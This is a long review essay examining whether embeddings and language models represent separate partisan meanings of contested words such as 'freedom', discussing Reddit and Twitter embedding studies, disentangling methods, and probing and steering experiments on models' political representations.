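The cosine similarity is 1,600 / 3,400 ≈ 0.47, which makes the semantic divergence 0.53.

One explanation is that everybody uses "freedom" to mean that the government leaves people alone. Republicans mostly resent the government over guns and taxes, and Democrats mostly resent it over abortion bans and obstacles to voting, so they use the word when discussing those subjects. If this is right, a Democrat who supports a gun ban will admit that it takes away some freedom but say the loss is worth it.

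The other explanation is that Republicans use "freedom" only for property and self-defence, while Democrats use it only for control over one's body and an equal say in elections. If so, a Democrat will say that a gun ban takes away no freedom.

These explanations predict different answers about the gun ban but the same table of counts, and so the same vector computed from it. A larger sample wouldn't distinguish them, and even one full of arguments about gun bans might not help much, because "this takes away our freedom" and "this takes away none of our freedom" have nearly the same words around "freedom".

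We can write the problem as a sum over topics:

P(c | s) = Σ P(t | s) × P(c | t, s)

Here P(c | s) is how often the neighbour c appears near the word in the text of side s. P(t | s) is the share of that side's uses that concern topic t, and P(c | t, s) is how often c appears near the word when that side is discussing t. The sides can differ in P(t | s), which is a difference of topic, and in P(c | t, s), which might be a difference of meaning, attitude, or subtopic. An ordinary embedding is learned from P(c | s), so it mixes all of these together.

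### Reading the tweets

An obvious remedy is to have people read the word in context and judge what it means. Two researchers did this with tweets that Americans posted between February and September 2021. They counted users as left-leaning if they followed at least two news outlets that the rating company AllSides classed as left, and as right-leaning if they followed at least two classed as right or lean right. In both cases, users also had to follow none of the major outlets in the other categories. The sample contained about 750,000 tweets from 6,201 left-leaning users and 733,000 from 4,785 right-leaning users.

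The researchers trained a separate embedding on each side's tweets, rotated one to line up with the other, and compared the 3,582 words and emoji that occurred at least 100 times on both sides. Among the more common items, the most divergent included "woke", "left", "lit", "wake up" and several face emoji.

They then chose eight items from the divergent end of the list: "woke", "wake up", "energy", "lit", "vet", and the laughing, crying and vomiting emoji. For each item they made 40 pairs of tweets: 20 with one tweet from each side, 10 with both from the left and 10 with both from the right. Both researchers rated every pair from 1 (the item has unrelated meanings in the two tweets) to 4 (identical meanings), and their ratings agreed well (correlation 0.87). The same-side pairs matter because a word with several senses will get low ratings even among users who share a political leaning.

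None of the eight terms the researchers tested had split into one meaning for the left and another for the right. Both sides used the emoji in much the same way. "Vet" more often meant a military veteran on the right and a veterinarian on the left, but each side used both senses. The left used "woke" in more varied ways, both for waking up and for being alert to prejudice. The researchers concluded that the terms have several senses, which the two sides use in different proportions.

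For these eight items, the embedding's ranking was nearly the reverse of the human one (a correlation of −0.9), mostly because the emoji scored as more divergent in the embedding than in human ratings. This supports the researchers' warning that cosine similarity reflects context and topic as well as meaning. It doesn't show that the embedding is useless across the whole vocabulary, because all eight items came from the top of the embedding's list.

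Eight items are very few, and none of them is a word like "fairness" or "freedom". "Vet" is also much easier to rate than "freedom" would be, because a soldier and an animal doctor are obviously different things. A reader who compares "the freedom to own a gun" with "the freedom to end a pregnancy" has to decide whether these are two senses or two applications of one sense, which is the question at issue. Rating pairs can expose ordinary ambiguity, but for contested words it probably needs a further question about whether the writer would accept the other side's example.

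### Feelings about people and parties

Attitude can push vectors apart in the same way as topic. In *Dialectograms*, Enggaard, Lohse and colleagues (2023) developed a way to see how two vectors differ. They compared about 512,000 comments from Reddit's r/Democrats with 577,000 from r/Republican, posted between 2011 and 2022. They excluded people who split their comments between the two forums more evenly than 90 to 10.

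After training an embedding on each forum and aligning the two, they took a word such as "republican" and subtracted one of its vectors from the other. The result is a direction O that runs from one forum's use of the word to the other's. They then measured how far every other word lies along this direction:

α = (v · O) / |O|

where v is the other word's vector and |O| is the length of O. They calculated α twice for each word, once with its vector from each forum. If a word lies at the r/Republican end both times, it helps to describe how r/Republican characteristically uses "republican".

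Words such as "constructive", "hopeful" and "misunderstood" were at the r/Republican end, while "filth", "treasonous" and "brainwash" were at the r/Democrats end. The names of politicians followed the same pattern, with talk of a candidate's merits on one side and abuse on the other. The word in r/Republican that was used most like r/Democrats' "democrat" was "republican". This is because each forum has one word for its own party and another for its opponents, even though "republican" refers to the same party in both forums.

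Enggaard and colleagues also ranked words by a new measure of how much they differ between the forums. A word scores high when the words that appear with it in only one forum lie at that forum's end of the direction. Of the top 25 words, 16 are politicians, parties or political labels, such as "biden", "gop" and "progressive". "Fairness", "freedom", "justice" and "capitalism" are not on the list.

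Hostility doesn't account for all the differences. In r/Democrats, "suppression" was associated with gerrymandering and legislatures, while in r/Republican it was associated with speech and censorship. This looks like a difference of topic, because anyone who understands "voter suppression" can also understand "suppression of free speech". "Juvenile" was associated with "reform" and "justice" in r/Democrats and with "violent" and "incarcerate" in r/Republican. Members of the two forums seem to disagree about what to do with young offenders, which they can do while agreeing about who is young.

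### Separating what a phrase refers to from who says it

If ordinary vectors mix a phrase's subject with the politics of the people who say it, it might be possible to separate the two. In *Are “Undocumented Workers” the Same as “Illegal Aliens”?*, Webson, Chen and colleagues tried to do so. They distinguished *denotation*, what a phrase refers to, from *connotation*, which in their experiment meant the party that tends to use it. "Estate tax" and "death tax" have the same denotation but different connotations.

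They started with a static embedding of congressional speech from 1981 to 2011, treating common phrases as single words. The training then worked as follows:

1. One network turns the original vectors into denotation vectors, and another turns them into connotation vectors.
2. For each kind of vector, two classifiers try to guess facts about the sentence it came from. One guesses which of 41 policy topics (or, in another version, which of 1,029 bills) the sentence concerns, and the other guesses the speaker's party.
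3. The denotation network gets a better score when the topic classifier succeeds and the party classifier's guesses are close to 50–50. The connotation network gets a better score when the reverse happens.
4. A further network tries to rebuild the original vector from the two new ones. This stops the first two networks from throwing away whatever the classifiers don't need.

Webson and colleagues needed fairly powerful classifiers. When they trained the system with a one-layer classifier, the party information seemed to be gone, but a four-layer classifier could still recover it as well as before.

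They tested the version trained on topics with words that one party used more than 70% of the time. For each word they looked at its ten nearest neighbours:

| Vectors | Neighbours from the same policy topic | Neighbours leaning to the same party |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 76% |
| Denotation | 53% | 59% |
| Connotation | 7% | 98% |

The similarity of "estate tax" and "death tax" was 0.89 in the original embedding. As intended, it rose to 0.97 between their denotation vectors and fell to 0.05 between their connotation vectors. The similarity of "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" moved the wrong way in both. Of the five pairs tested in this version, four moved in the right direction for denotation and three for connotation.

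Ordinary word vectors mix party with subject matter, and researchers can partly separate the two. This makes the topic-and-attitude view more plausible, but it doesn't test for partisan senses. Webson and colleagues compared two phrases for one thing, whereas partisan senses would be different meanings of one word. Their system gives "freedom" a single denotation vector, however many senses the word has. They also counted "capitalism" and "free market" as having the same denotation, which some of capitalism's critics and defenders would dispute.

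A second experiment suggests that separating denotation from connotation can make search results less relevant. Webson and colleagues used their vectors, this time trained on partisan news, to rank articles for a search engine. With the original vectors, 57% of the top results for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning outlets. With the denotation vectors, the results were almost evenly balanced. But in a sample of ten queries, the share of relevant articles among the top ten results fell from 78% to 37%. The drop may reflect a cruder separation, since the news articles had no topic labels. A defender of partisan senses could also argue that political words lose some of their meaning when the politics is removed.

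### Rare words and unequal samples

Chance also adds to the distance between two vectors, as it did with the congressional phrases, and it adds most for rare words. Suppose both sides use "freedom" the same way, half the time near "voting" and half the time near "market". With only four uses on each side, we could easily find three near "voting" and one near "market" on one side, and the reverse on the other, which gives a divergence of 0.40. With 400 uses on each side, equally bad luck would give counts of about 210 and 190 on one side, and the reverse on the other, for a divergence of 0.005.

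Enggaard and colleagues found this pattern in their forums, where the correlation between a word's frequency and its cosine distance was −0.51. The words with the greatest distances included "spur", "airline" and "sheet", which was divided between toilet paper and fact sheets. They cite controlled experiments in which much of such a correlation reappeared even though there was no real change. When Enggaard and colleagues adjusted the training so that common pairs of words no longer counted for more than rare ones, the correlation vanished. But the proportion of words whose nearest match in the other forum was a different word rose from 11% to 67%, so they abandoned the adjustment.

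The size of the whole sample matters too. Enggaard and colleagues used a method much like the embedding regression described earlier to compare the forums in each of 19 periods. The typical distance between the forums had a correlation of −0.98 with the amount of text in the period. Taken at face value, this would mean that Democrats and Republicans spoke more alike whenever Reddit was busier. The larger study of political Reddit instead found that divergence rose as the forums grew. The two studies used different methods, and their results suggest that growth in the amount of text can bias a trend in either direction.

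A large sample on one side can't make up for a small one on the other. For a simple average, the random error in the squared distance between the sides is roughly proportional to

1/n₁ + 1/n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of uses on each side. With 100 uses on both sides this comes to 0.02. Raising one side to 10,000 uses only halves it, to about 0.01, because the scarcer side still contributes as much error as before.

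### Words that nobody argues about

If vectors for "capitalism" differ between left and right because the two sides mean different things by the word, vectors for "table" should differ much less. Hoeken (2022) checked this in *Using Language Models for Analyzing Semantic Variation between Dutch Social Communities* with two Dutch Reddit forums, one socialist and one for supporters of the right-wing nationalist party Forum voor Democratie.

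Hoeken first measured how similar a word's vectors are when there is no difference of party, by splitting the right-wing forum's comments at random into two halves. Each word then had one vector from the left and two from the right. The vectors were simple ones based on counts. Each number in them shows how much more often a given neighbour c occurs near the word w than chance would predict:

PPMI(w, c) = max(log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))], 0)

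The cosine similarities for some of the political words, and for some everyday words that Hoeken used as controls, were as follows (translated from Dutch):

| Word | Left and right | Two halves of the right |
|---|---|---|
| capitalism | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| climate | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| taxes | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Average of 12 political words | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| blue | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| warm | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| table | 0.02 | 0.08 |
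| Average of 12 everyday words | 0.07 | 0.15 |

All 12 political words were less similar between the forums than within the right-wing forum, but so were all 12 everyday words. In both groups, the average similarity between the forums was about half of what it was within one forum. The result for the political words is therefore weaker evidence of partisan usage than it would be on its own.

The socialists used "blue" when discussing the Dutch tax authority, which sends its letters in blue envelopes. The right-wing forum used it for Twitter's blue check marks. They used the word in the same sense to describe different things.

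Hoeken thought that the sides might really understand a wide range of words differently, but acknowledged that topic could explain the results for the everyday words. Topic seems the better explanation. Because the method also finds a political divide in "table", finding one in "capitalism" is weak evidence that the sides understand that word differently.

The neighbours of "capitalism" fit the topic-and-attitude view fairly well. In both forums, the ten nearest words included "socialism" and "communism", so the word was grouped with the same economic systems. The left's list also included "exploitation", "imperialism" and a swear word. "Innovation" was on it too, mostly because people were denying that capitalism deserves the credit for it.

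Hoeken then repeated the comparison with activations from BERTje, a Dutch version of the language model BERT. The political words were just as similar between the forums as within one (0.78 in both cases), but the measure may have been too insensitive to detect a difference in meaning. In *Methodological Insights in Detecting Subtle Semantic Shifts*, Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues (2023) tested an English BERT by replacing "guns" with "taxes" throughout a copy of a pro-Trump forum's comments. "Taxes" now appeared in comments about firearms, yet its average distance from ordinary uses of "taxes" hardly changed (0.251, compared with 0.242) and remained far below the normal distance between "guns" and "taxes" (0.715).

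Hoeken's thesis contains a somewhat better test, which used only the model's last layer after further training on the forums. Similarity fell from 0.71 to 0.50 in a similar swap of two unrelated words, but the measure still found no gap between left and right. This is some evidence against a very large difference in meaning, although partisan senses of "capitalism" would differ much more subtly than two unrelated words do.

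Hoeken and colleagues had more success when they hid the political word and had BERT predict it. For all 12 Dutch and all 12 English words, the predictions differed more between the sides than within a side. For "income", the predictions that set the pro-Trump forum apart included "money" and "property", while those for a pro-Clinton forum included "social" and "gender". But because the word was hidden, the predictions depended only on the surrounding text, so they show again that the sides use the words in different contexts.

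### Checks for a fair comparison

A sound study would compare the distance between the two sides with the distance between two halves of the same side, as Hoeken did, but it should keep all of each person's comments in the same half. The Dutch right-wing forum's 150,000 comments came from about 5,200 people. If the comments were split at random, most regular posters would end up in both halves, as would many of their conversations. This overlap makes the halves look more alike than two separate groups of right-wing people would, which could well explain part of the gap for "table".

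Researchers should also shuffle the party labels, as in embedding regression. Here too, they should move all of a person's comments together. Otherwise, one person's favourite phrase will be spread evenly over both groups and make the shuffled distances too small.

Every comparison should also use the same number of occurrences of the word. In Hoeken's data, the left used "capitalism" 1,890 times, while the two halves of the right used it 239 and 271 times. For "blue", the counts were 55, 92 and 109. So for "capitalism", the comparison between forums had more text than the comparison within one forum, and for "blue" it had less. Drawing equal samples at random would remove this difference.

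None of these three checks controls for topic. A shuffled-label test can correctly show that the blue envelopes and the blue check marks are not a coincidence, but not whether topic explains them. To control for topic, researchers need to compare what the two sides say about the same subject. For example, they could use Webson and colleagues' bill labels to compare Democrats' and Republicans' uses of "freedom" in debates on the same bill, giving each bill the same weight for both parties. In the earlier formula, this makes P(t | s) the same for both parties and leaves only differences in P(c | t, s).

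It also helps to include everyday words as controls and to plant a known difference in the text. Enggaard and colleagues swapped pairs of words in a copy of one forum's comments, to degrees between 10% and 100%, and found that cosine distance ranked the swapped words by degree very well (a correlation of about 0.9 for the static embeddings). So static embeddings can detect real changes in how people use a word, but they can't show whether its meaning has changed.

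### Whether typical uses are part of the meaning

Those who see real differences in meaning can object to the demand for matched topics. Webson and colleagues write that philosophers have long disagreed about what meaning is. Some emphasise the things a word refers to, while others, who hold a view called *conceptual role semantics*, emphasise the inferences people can draw from it. A popular compromise is that meaning includes both. If inferences are part of meaning, then the cases people typically apply a word to, and the conclusions they draw from it, may be too.

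This is more plausible for "freedom" than for "police", because there is no official list of what counts as freedom. People learn the word largely from examples and judge new cases by how much they resemble those examples.

Suppose one person has mostly heard "freedom" in discussions of gun confiscation and taxes, and another in discussions of abortion bans and closed polling stations. A city then cancels the only bus that poor residents can take to a clinic. The first person may think nobody has lost any freedom, because the city has taken nothing and forbidden nothing. The second may think the cancellation limits freedom in much the same way as closing a polling station. If so, a difference in topic has led them to apply the word differently, and a study that matched topics would have discarded the evidence of that cause.

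This reply can prove too much. If every typical use is part of a word's meaning, the Dutch forums have partisan senses of "blue", and any two people who disagree about anything mean slightly different things by their words. A defender of partisan senses has to say which uses count. The rough test given earlier suggests the most reasonable answer, which is that a use counts when it changes people's verdicts on new cases. Dutch socialists who think of tax envelopes when they hear "blue" will still agree with their opponents about the colour of a car. To find out whether Democrats and Republicans would agree about the bus, researchers have to ask both sides about the same bus.

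## The case that models keep one meaning and mark the speaker's side separately

A language model could predict that Democrats and Republicans would disagree about the cancelled bus without storing two meanings of "freedom". It could store one meaning, keep track of which side is speaking, and use both to predict the next word. Readers do something similar with a letter to the editor. They guess the writer's politics from the first few lines and adjust what they expect the writer to say about schools or taxes, while still giving the words the same meanings.

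We can write this view as a formula. Let h(w, s) be the activation for a word w when side s is speaking, with s = 1 for a Republican and s = −1 for a Democrat:

h(w, s) = m(w) + s d + s i(w)

Here m(w) is what the word contributes regardless of who says it, and d is a direction that marks the speaker's political side and is the same for every word. The last term, i(w), is any remaining difference between how the sides use that word. If a model keeps one meaning for each word and marks the speaker's side separately, d should be substantial and i(w) should be small, even for contested words. If it has partisan senses of "freedom", i(w) should be large for "freedom" and close to zero for "Tuesday".

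There is now a lot of evidence that models have something like d. There is much less evidence about i(w), because few of the experiments look at individual words.

### A few dimensions shared by many words

Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2022), in *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology*, found a shared component of this kind without telling their program which texts came from the left or the right. They used comments from political forums on Reddit, from 108 forums in 2013 to 412 in 2019, and a list of 1,000 political words and phrases for each year, such as "abortion" and "social security". For each year, the method worked as follows:

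1. Run the language model BERT on the comments and average its activations for a word, such as "abortion", within each forum. Each forum then has its own vector of 768 numbers for "abortion".
2. Link the forums that share unusually many users. People tend to spend their time in forums they agree with, so the links contain political information even though nobody has labelled the forums.
3. Train a network to predict the links from the forums' vectors, one word at a time. The network may rotate the vectors first, which loses no information, but it pays a penalty for each rotated dimension that it uses.
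4. Keep only the dimensions that the network still uses at the end of training.

Between 6 and 19 of the 768 dimensions survived, depending on the year. Hofmann and colleagues tested them on words and links left out of training. They measured AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen linked pair of forums scores higher than a randomly chosen unlinked pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The surviving dimensions averaged 0.692 and the full vectors 0.698. Neither figure is very high, but the few surviving dimensions did nearly as well as all 768 on new words, as we would expect if d is the same for every word.

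To find out whether these dimensions had to do with left and right, Hofmann and colleagues trained a classifier to tell vectors from a socialist forum apart from vectors from a conservative one. Its accuracy on new vectors was:

| Dimensions used | 2013 | 2016 | 2019 | Average, 2013–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The few that survived | 95% | 90% | 62% | 82% |
| All 768 | 89% | 79% | 84% | 83% |
| All the others | 70% | 72% | 84% | 76% |

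The decline after 2016 probably reflects a change in politics. By 2019 the remaining dimensions separated a pro-Trump forum from an anti-Trump one, so the method seems to pick up whatever dispute divides the users at the time.

The bottom row fits poorly with the idea of a separate marker. If that idea were right, removing the shared component should reduce the classifier's accuracy to near 50%, but it stayed at about 75%. This may be partly because the penalty favored dropping any dimension that duplicated another. Topic may also explain some of it, since each vector is an average over whatever the forum was discussing.

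The surviving dimensions also contain more than a label for the speaker. Hofmann and colleagues treated 972 pairs of opposites as semantic axes and checked which ones the dimensions captured best. The strongest included moral and immoral, biased and impartial, and useful and useless, while the weakest included north and south, and first and second. The shared component therefore looks much like attitude, and the result supports the topic-and-attitude view about as well as the view that models mark the speaker's side. BERT's only information about who wrote a comment was the comment itself.

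Some words' vectors also spread further along these dimensions than others. In the 2016 data, the forums' vectors for "lgbt" formed a long ellipse, with left-wing forums at one end and right-wing forums at the other, while their vectors for "private server" stayed bunched together. If the model added the same d to every word, both sets of vectors would spread equally. Either the marker gets stronger when people argue about certain subjects, or i(w) is not small.

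### What a model expects a politician to say

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of a politician's partisan side in the activations of three small chat models before any political word had appeared. They asked each model for a statement by an American politician, started its reply with "In 2019, [politician's name] said that", and recorded its activations. They did this for 552 politicians, including every member of the 2019–2021 Congress and the president.

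Each layer of such a model contains several *attention heads*, units that bring information from earlier words to later ones. Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 of them. Kim and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard measure that uses voting records to place lawmakers between −1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative). They trained each probe on half of the politicians, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

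The best probe for each model ranked politicians much as their votes did, with rank correlations of 0.854 for Llama, 0.846 for Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.861 for Vicuna-7b. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15. More flexible probes that could draw curved boundaries did hardly any better (0.855 for Llama), so a straight line through activation space seems to describe what the heads contain well.

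To check whether the models were simply remembering famous politicians' voting scores, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without further training, to the names of 400 news outlets followed by "reported that". The combined predictions of Llama's 32 best heads correlated at 0.798 with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, which has a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning analyst judge each article together. Memorised voting scores can't explain this result, because news outlets don't vote, but the models have surely read a great deal about which outlets are liberal and which are conservative. The probes' success on outlets shows that the models represent a liberal senator and a liberal newspaper in a similar way, as they would need to if they marked the speaker's side.

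The direction can also register a political view when no speaker is named. When the models wrote essays on issues such as abortion, Kim and colleagues read the probe's output after each word. The probe indicated a liberal perspective as the model wrote that a woman has the right to make decisions about her own body, and a conservative one as the model described abortion as ending a human life. These are selected examples rather than a systematic test, but they suggest that the direction tracks the view under discussion from one sentence to the next.

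Kim and colleagues then steered the models by adding the probes' directions to between 16 and 96 of the best heads. The models wrote 1,134 short statements on nine issues, and GPT-4o rated how liberal or conservative each one sounded. Its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human raters. With at least 64 heads steered, the correlation between steering strength and the text's slant was 0.61 for Llama and just under 0.4 for the other two models. So the models use these directions, or something close to them, when they write.

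Steering worked best for immigration and abortion and less well for free speech, the issue closest to the contested word "freedom". Kim and colleagues think this is because people hold a wider range of positions on immigration and abortion. Almost every American politician favours free speech, so there may be little room for steering to change the attitude expressed. But a rating from liberal to conservative is also a poor way to detect a change of meaning. A statement against government censorship and one against corporate control of the news might both be rated in the middle of the scale, even if they relied on different ideas of what makes speech free.

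### Reading party from a tweet

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. Tam asked the chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to name the party of each tweet's author, and it was right 64.4% of the time. Some errors were unavoidable because tweets such as a senator's "Happy Festivus" give few clues about the author's party.

Tam then recorded the activation at the last word (or piece of a word) of every tweet, at each of the model's 32 layers, and trained a linear probe to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first few layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14, and rose to 0.945 by the end. The model therefore seems to compute the author's side in the first half of its layers and retain it through the rest.

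At layer 18, where Tam ran the steering experiments, the probe's direction also separated the tweets with an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets left out of training. The direction from the average Democratic activation to the average Republican one had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam concludes from this gap that the model represents party in several dimensions. That may well be true, but a single dimension can produce the same gap.

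Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first is s + t, where s is 1 for a Republican and −1 for a Democrat, and t depends on the tweet's topic. The second number is just t. If the parties' topics average out the same, subtracting the averages gives the direction (2, 0). This uses the first number alone, so topic gets in the way. If t has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5, the AUC is about 0.71. A trained probe can instead learn the weights (1, −1), which subtract the second number from the first and leave exactly s, so it makes no mistakes. Side has one dimension in this example, and the difference of averages does badly only because topic varies along the same direction. (The example also shows that the best direction for reading side need not be the one along which side changes the activations.)

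Tam does not describe keeping all of a member's tweets in either the training set or the test set, so the probe may have succeeded partly by recognising individual members. The experiment with lawmakers' names doesn't have this problem, because each politician appeared in only one half of the data.

Tam also trained sparse autoencoders to find out what the direction consists of. At layer 18, one that described each tweet with 64 of 32,768 possible features kept most of the information about party (AUC 0.911). Five of the ten features that mattered most for telling the parties apart had recognisable political content. One fired on attacks on the Biden administration over the tax authorities, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another fired on tweets about voting rights and democracy, and its top 30 were all Democratic.

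These features look like party talking points. None of those Tam describes is a general marker of a Republican speaker or a Republican version of a word such as "freedom". The feature for voting rights and democracy comes closest to a partisan sense, but it would also fire mostly on Democratic tweets if Democrats tweeted about voting rights more often. To distinguish a partisan sense from a topic, someone would have to check whether the feature also fires when a Republican writes about democracy.

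*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a companion paper, suggests that some of the direction reflects style. Tam gave the same model the openings of 84 sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be". Nearly all of them scored on the Republican side of the direction, although the model completed them with balanced summaries. The feature that contributed most to these scores responded to numbered points, citations and formal language, and 18 of its 20 top tweets were by Republicans. So the probe had learned to associate formal, itemised tweets with Republicans in Congress, an association that has nothing to do with what their words mean.

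The five features with political content stayed at exactly zero for all 84 openings. This fits the idea of a marker separate from the words, because the model processed "abortion" without activating any of the features that indicate an author's party. However, Tam trained the autoencoder only on tweets, so it may not work well on half-finished sentences.

### Steering "the American Dream"

A single prompt in Tam's steering experiments comes closest to testing a contested phrase: "What does the American Dream mean today?" When steered slightly to the left, the model described a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates that shows how people have used the idea of the American Dream to justify brutality towards people of colour. When steered equally far to the right, it described an episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour*, a conservative podcast, about how the Dream has evolved and relates to liberty.

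The two answers don't clearly give the phrase two meanings, though they differ greatly in tone and come from different intellectual traditions. In both, the American Dream is a national ideal with a long history. One writer thinks the ideal has served as an excuse for cruelty, and the other connects it to something he values. Neither says what a person must have achieved to be living the Dream, which is where partisan senses would show. A better test would give the steered model a series of cases, such as a nurse who rents her flat but has a secure pension, and ask whether each person has achieved the American Dream.

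Another of Tam's prompts shows why a changed answer isn't enough to establish that a word has separate partisan senses. When asked for the best places in the United States to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle after a push to the left, and praised their food trucks and live music. After a push to the right, it recommended Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa, and gave figures on the cost of living. These answers don't suggest that "best" has a partisan sense. Liberals and conservatives look for different things in a city, or the model predicts that they do. The American Dream may be a similar case.

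Steering also made the model invent quotations. When steered to the right, it completed "Medicare for All would" with an attack attributed to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks, including a figure for the tax increase. Tam could not find a source for this quotation or several others. The people quoted were real and generally belonged to the side the model was steered toward, so the direction seems to carry information about who would be speaking as well as what they would say.

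The speaker and the opinion did not always match. For the prompt "Packing the Supreme Court would be", steering left produced an invented remark by Barack Obama, who called court packing a grave threat to democracy. Steering right produced a defence of the constitutionality of adding justices. Adding justices has mostly been a Democratic proposal, so steering left paired a Democratic speaker with the more Republican opinion. This fits a marker for the speaker better than a switch between meanings, but it is one prompt out of 150. Tam gives example outputs but no success rate, and *The Neutral Mask* acknowledges that steering sometimes pushed the text the wrong way.

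If the model stored side in one separate place, removing it should leave neutral text. Tam tried this by subtracting the part of each activation h that lies along the probe's direction ŵ, a vector of length 1:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

The prompt "Bernie Sanders represents" produced a plain statement that he represents Vermont in the Senate. But "Medicare for All would" still produced the conservative complaint that it would be a step back for patient care and doctors' autonomy, and "Repealing Obamacare would" still produced a liberal warning of a public health crisis. "Packing the Supreme Court would be" produced an article with an invented byline, so partisan steering can't have caused all the fabrications.

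Tam suggests that the model's political leaning may be spread throughout its weights, that party may be represented along more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what the experiment removed. The first two explanations are hard to reconcile with a single marker, though a marker with several dimensions would fit the second. A simpler possibility is that "Medicare for All" and "Repealing Obamacare" are each associated with particular arguments, and a model could repeat the most familiar one without representing any speaker.

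### More than one left and right

If models mark the speaker's side separately from a word's meaning, that marker should be much the same for every subject. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) partly supports this. It examined how two open models represent texts about the economy and globalisation, and found that left, centre and right texts fell roughly in order along one main direction for each subject. So the models seem to represent side as a matter of degree, but this doesn't establish that the two subjects share the same direction.

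Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, compared such directions with one another. They replaced the single axis with four:

| Dimension | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | equality | market |
| Diplomatic | globe | nation |
| Civil | liberty | authority |
| Society | progress | tradition |

They collected 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write left-wing and right-wing comments on them, using a list of keywords for each end of each dimension. This gave about 10,000 statements. Then they computed concept vectors for the four dimensions at every layer of eight open models.

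If a model had only one direction for political side, the vectors for economic equality (left) and civil authority (right) should point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity close to −1. If economic and civil questions were unrelated, the similarity should be close to 0. In Llama3-8B, one method gave 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28, where the vectors were nearly at right angles.

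Hu and colleagues interpret the 0.85 as a confusion of left with right that the model resolves in its later layers. But people who want equality and people who want authority both usually call for the government to act, and "regulation" is on GPT-4o's keyword lists for both. An early layer that represents the subject of a statement more than its politics would therefore place the two together. The figure also depends on a method that finds a line through the activations and then labels one end as the left. This method was the least accurate of the three that Hu and colleagues tried, and labeling one line backwards would turn −0.85 into 0.85.

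If equality resembles authority, then their opposites, market and liberty, should also resemble each other. At layer 20, Hu and colleagues found that right-wing statements about markets were partly mixed with left-wing statements about civil liberty. Both kinds of statement tend to object to government interference, and one of the right-wing economic examples calls for more "economic freedom". The mixture could be a sign that the model uses one concept of freedom from interference for both a conservative talking about taxes and a liberal talking about abortion. This is speculative, since GPT-4o may just have used similar phrases in both kinds of statement, but the mixture is closer to evidence about the meaning of "freedom" than the probes' accuracy scores are.

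The near-right angle at layer 28 is evidence against a single direction for the speaker's side. A defender of the marker theory could reply that a model may keep several markers, such as one for economic views and one for civil ones, since some people who favor free markets are socially liberal. This is reasonable, but each extra marker makes the theory harder to distinguish from its rivals. If every contested word had its own marker, the markers would be no different from i(w).

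How Hu and colleagues made their data also limits what the vectors can show. They decided in advance that liberty belongs to the left and authority to the right, and GPT-4o wrote statements to match. Many conservatives would say that liberty is their own cause. The probes classified new statements very well (about 96% on average for Llama3-8B), but a probe could do so by picking up the keywords. The probes also did well on statements from other sources, and better than a probe trained on a single left-right axis. However, some of these statements came from the same online political quiz that supplied the keywords.

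In one of their steering examples, which bears directly on fairness, they asked Mistral-7B whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. When steered left on the economic dimension, the model questioned its legitimacy because inherited wealth doesn't reflect a person's own effort or value to society. When steered right, it was enthusiastic about passing wealth on to loved ones. The verdict changed in the expected direction, but the left-wing answer relied on reward for effort, the conception of fairness that Americans usually associate with conservatives. If steering had switched the model to a left-wing sense of "fair", we would expect an argument based on equal shares. A single answer can't settle much, and the question didn't include the word "fair", but the example shows that the side a model takes and its conception of fairness can vary separately.

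### Side spreads from one subject to another

Models' answers also suggest that they connect a speaker's views on different subjects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to questions about economics. The right-wing version favoured free markets and low spending, in dry academic prose that didn't mention parties or politicians. Training on it moved the model's answers to the right on most other subjects they tested, including criminal justice and the environment. Training on left-wing economics moved them to the left. Even training on musical taste, with country music for the right and pop, indie and hip-hop for the left, had a political effect.

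If the model had learned only how conservatives use economic terms, its answers about prisons probably wouldn't have changed. Graham and colleagues think that it inferred an ideological identity from the training answers and applied it everywhere. Their results on leading questions support this less clearly. They scored the model's answers for extremism from 0 to 1. Training on right-wing economics raised the score for extreme right-wing views from 0.09 to 0.28, but also raised the score for extreme left-wing views from 0.11 to 0.31. Some of the effect must therefore come from the model agreeing more readily with whatever the question implies.

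A single phrase can indicate a side. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on political questions that differed only in contested terminology, as "estate tax" and "death tax" do. Changing the wording reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for the open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed models. Telling the models that the user was liberal or conservative also shifted their answers towards the user's side. A model could handle both cues with the same internal marker, which would be simpler than using two, but its answers alone can't show whether it does.

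### Knowing the speaker and knowing the sense

So language models clearly keep track of the speaker's political side. They would need this marker just as much if each contested word had two meanings, which means its presence doesn't show that they keep a single meaning and use the marker to handle the differences between the parties.

"Pants" means trousers in the United States and underwear in Britain. A model that predicts British and American text well has to infer a writer's country from cues such as the spelling "colour" or mentions of petrol, and a probe could probably find a direction for nationality easily. That direction would exist alongside two senses of "pants" and one sense of "water", so the probe's accuracy would not show which word had two senses. A direction for party could likewise exist whether the model encodes one sense of "freedom" or two.

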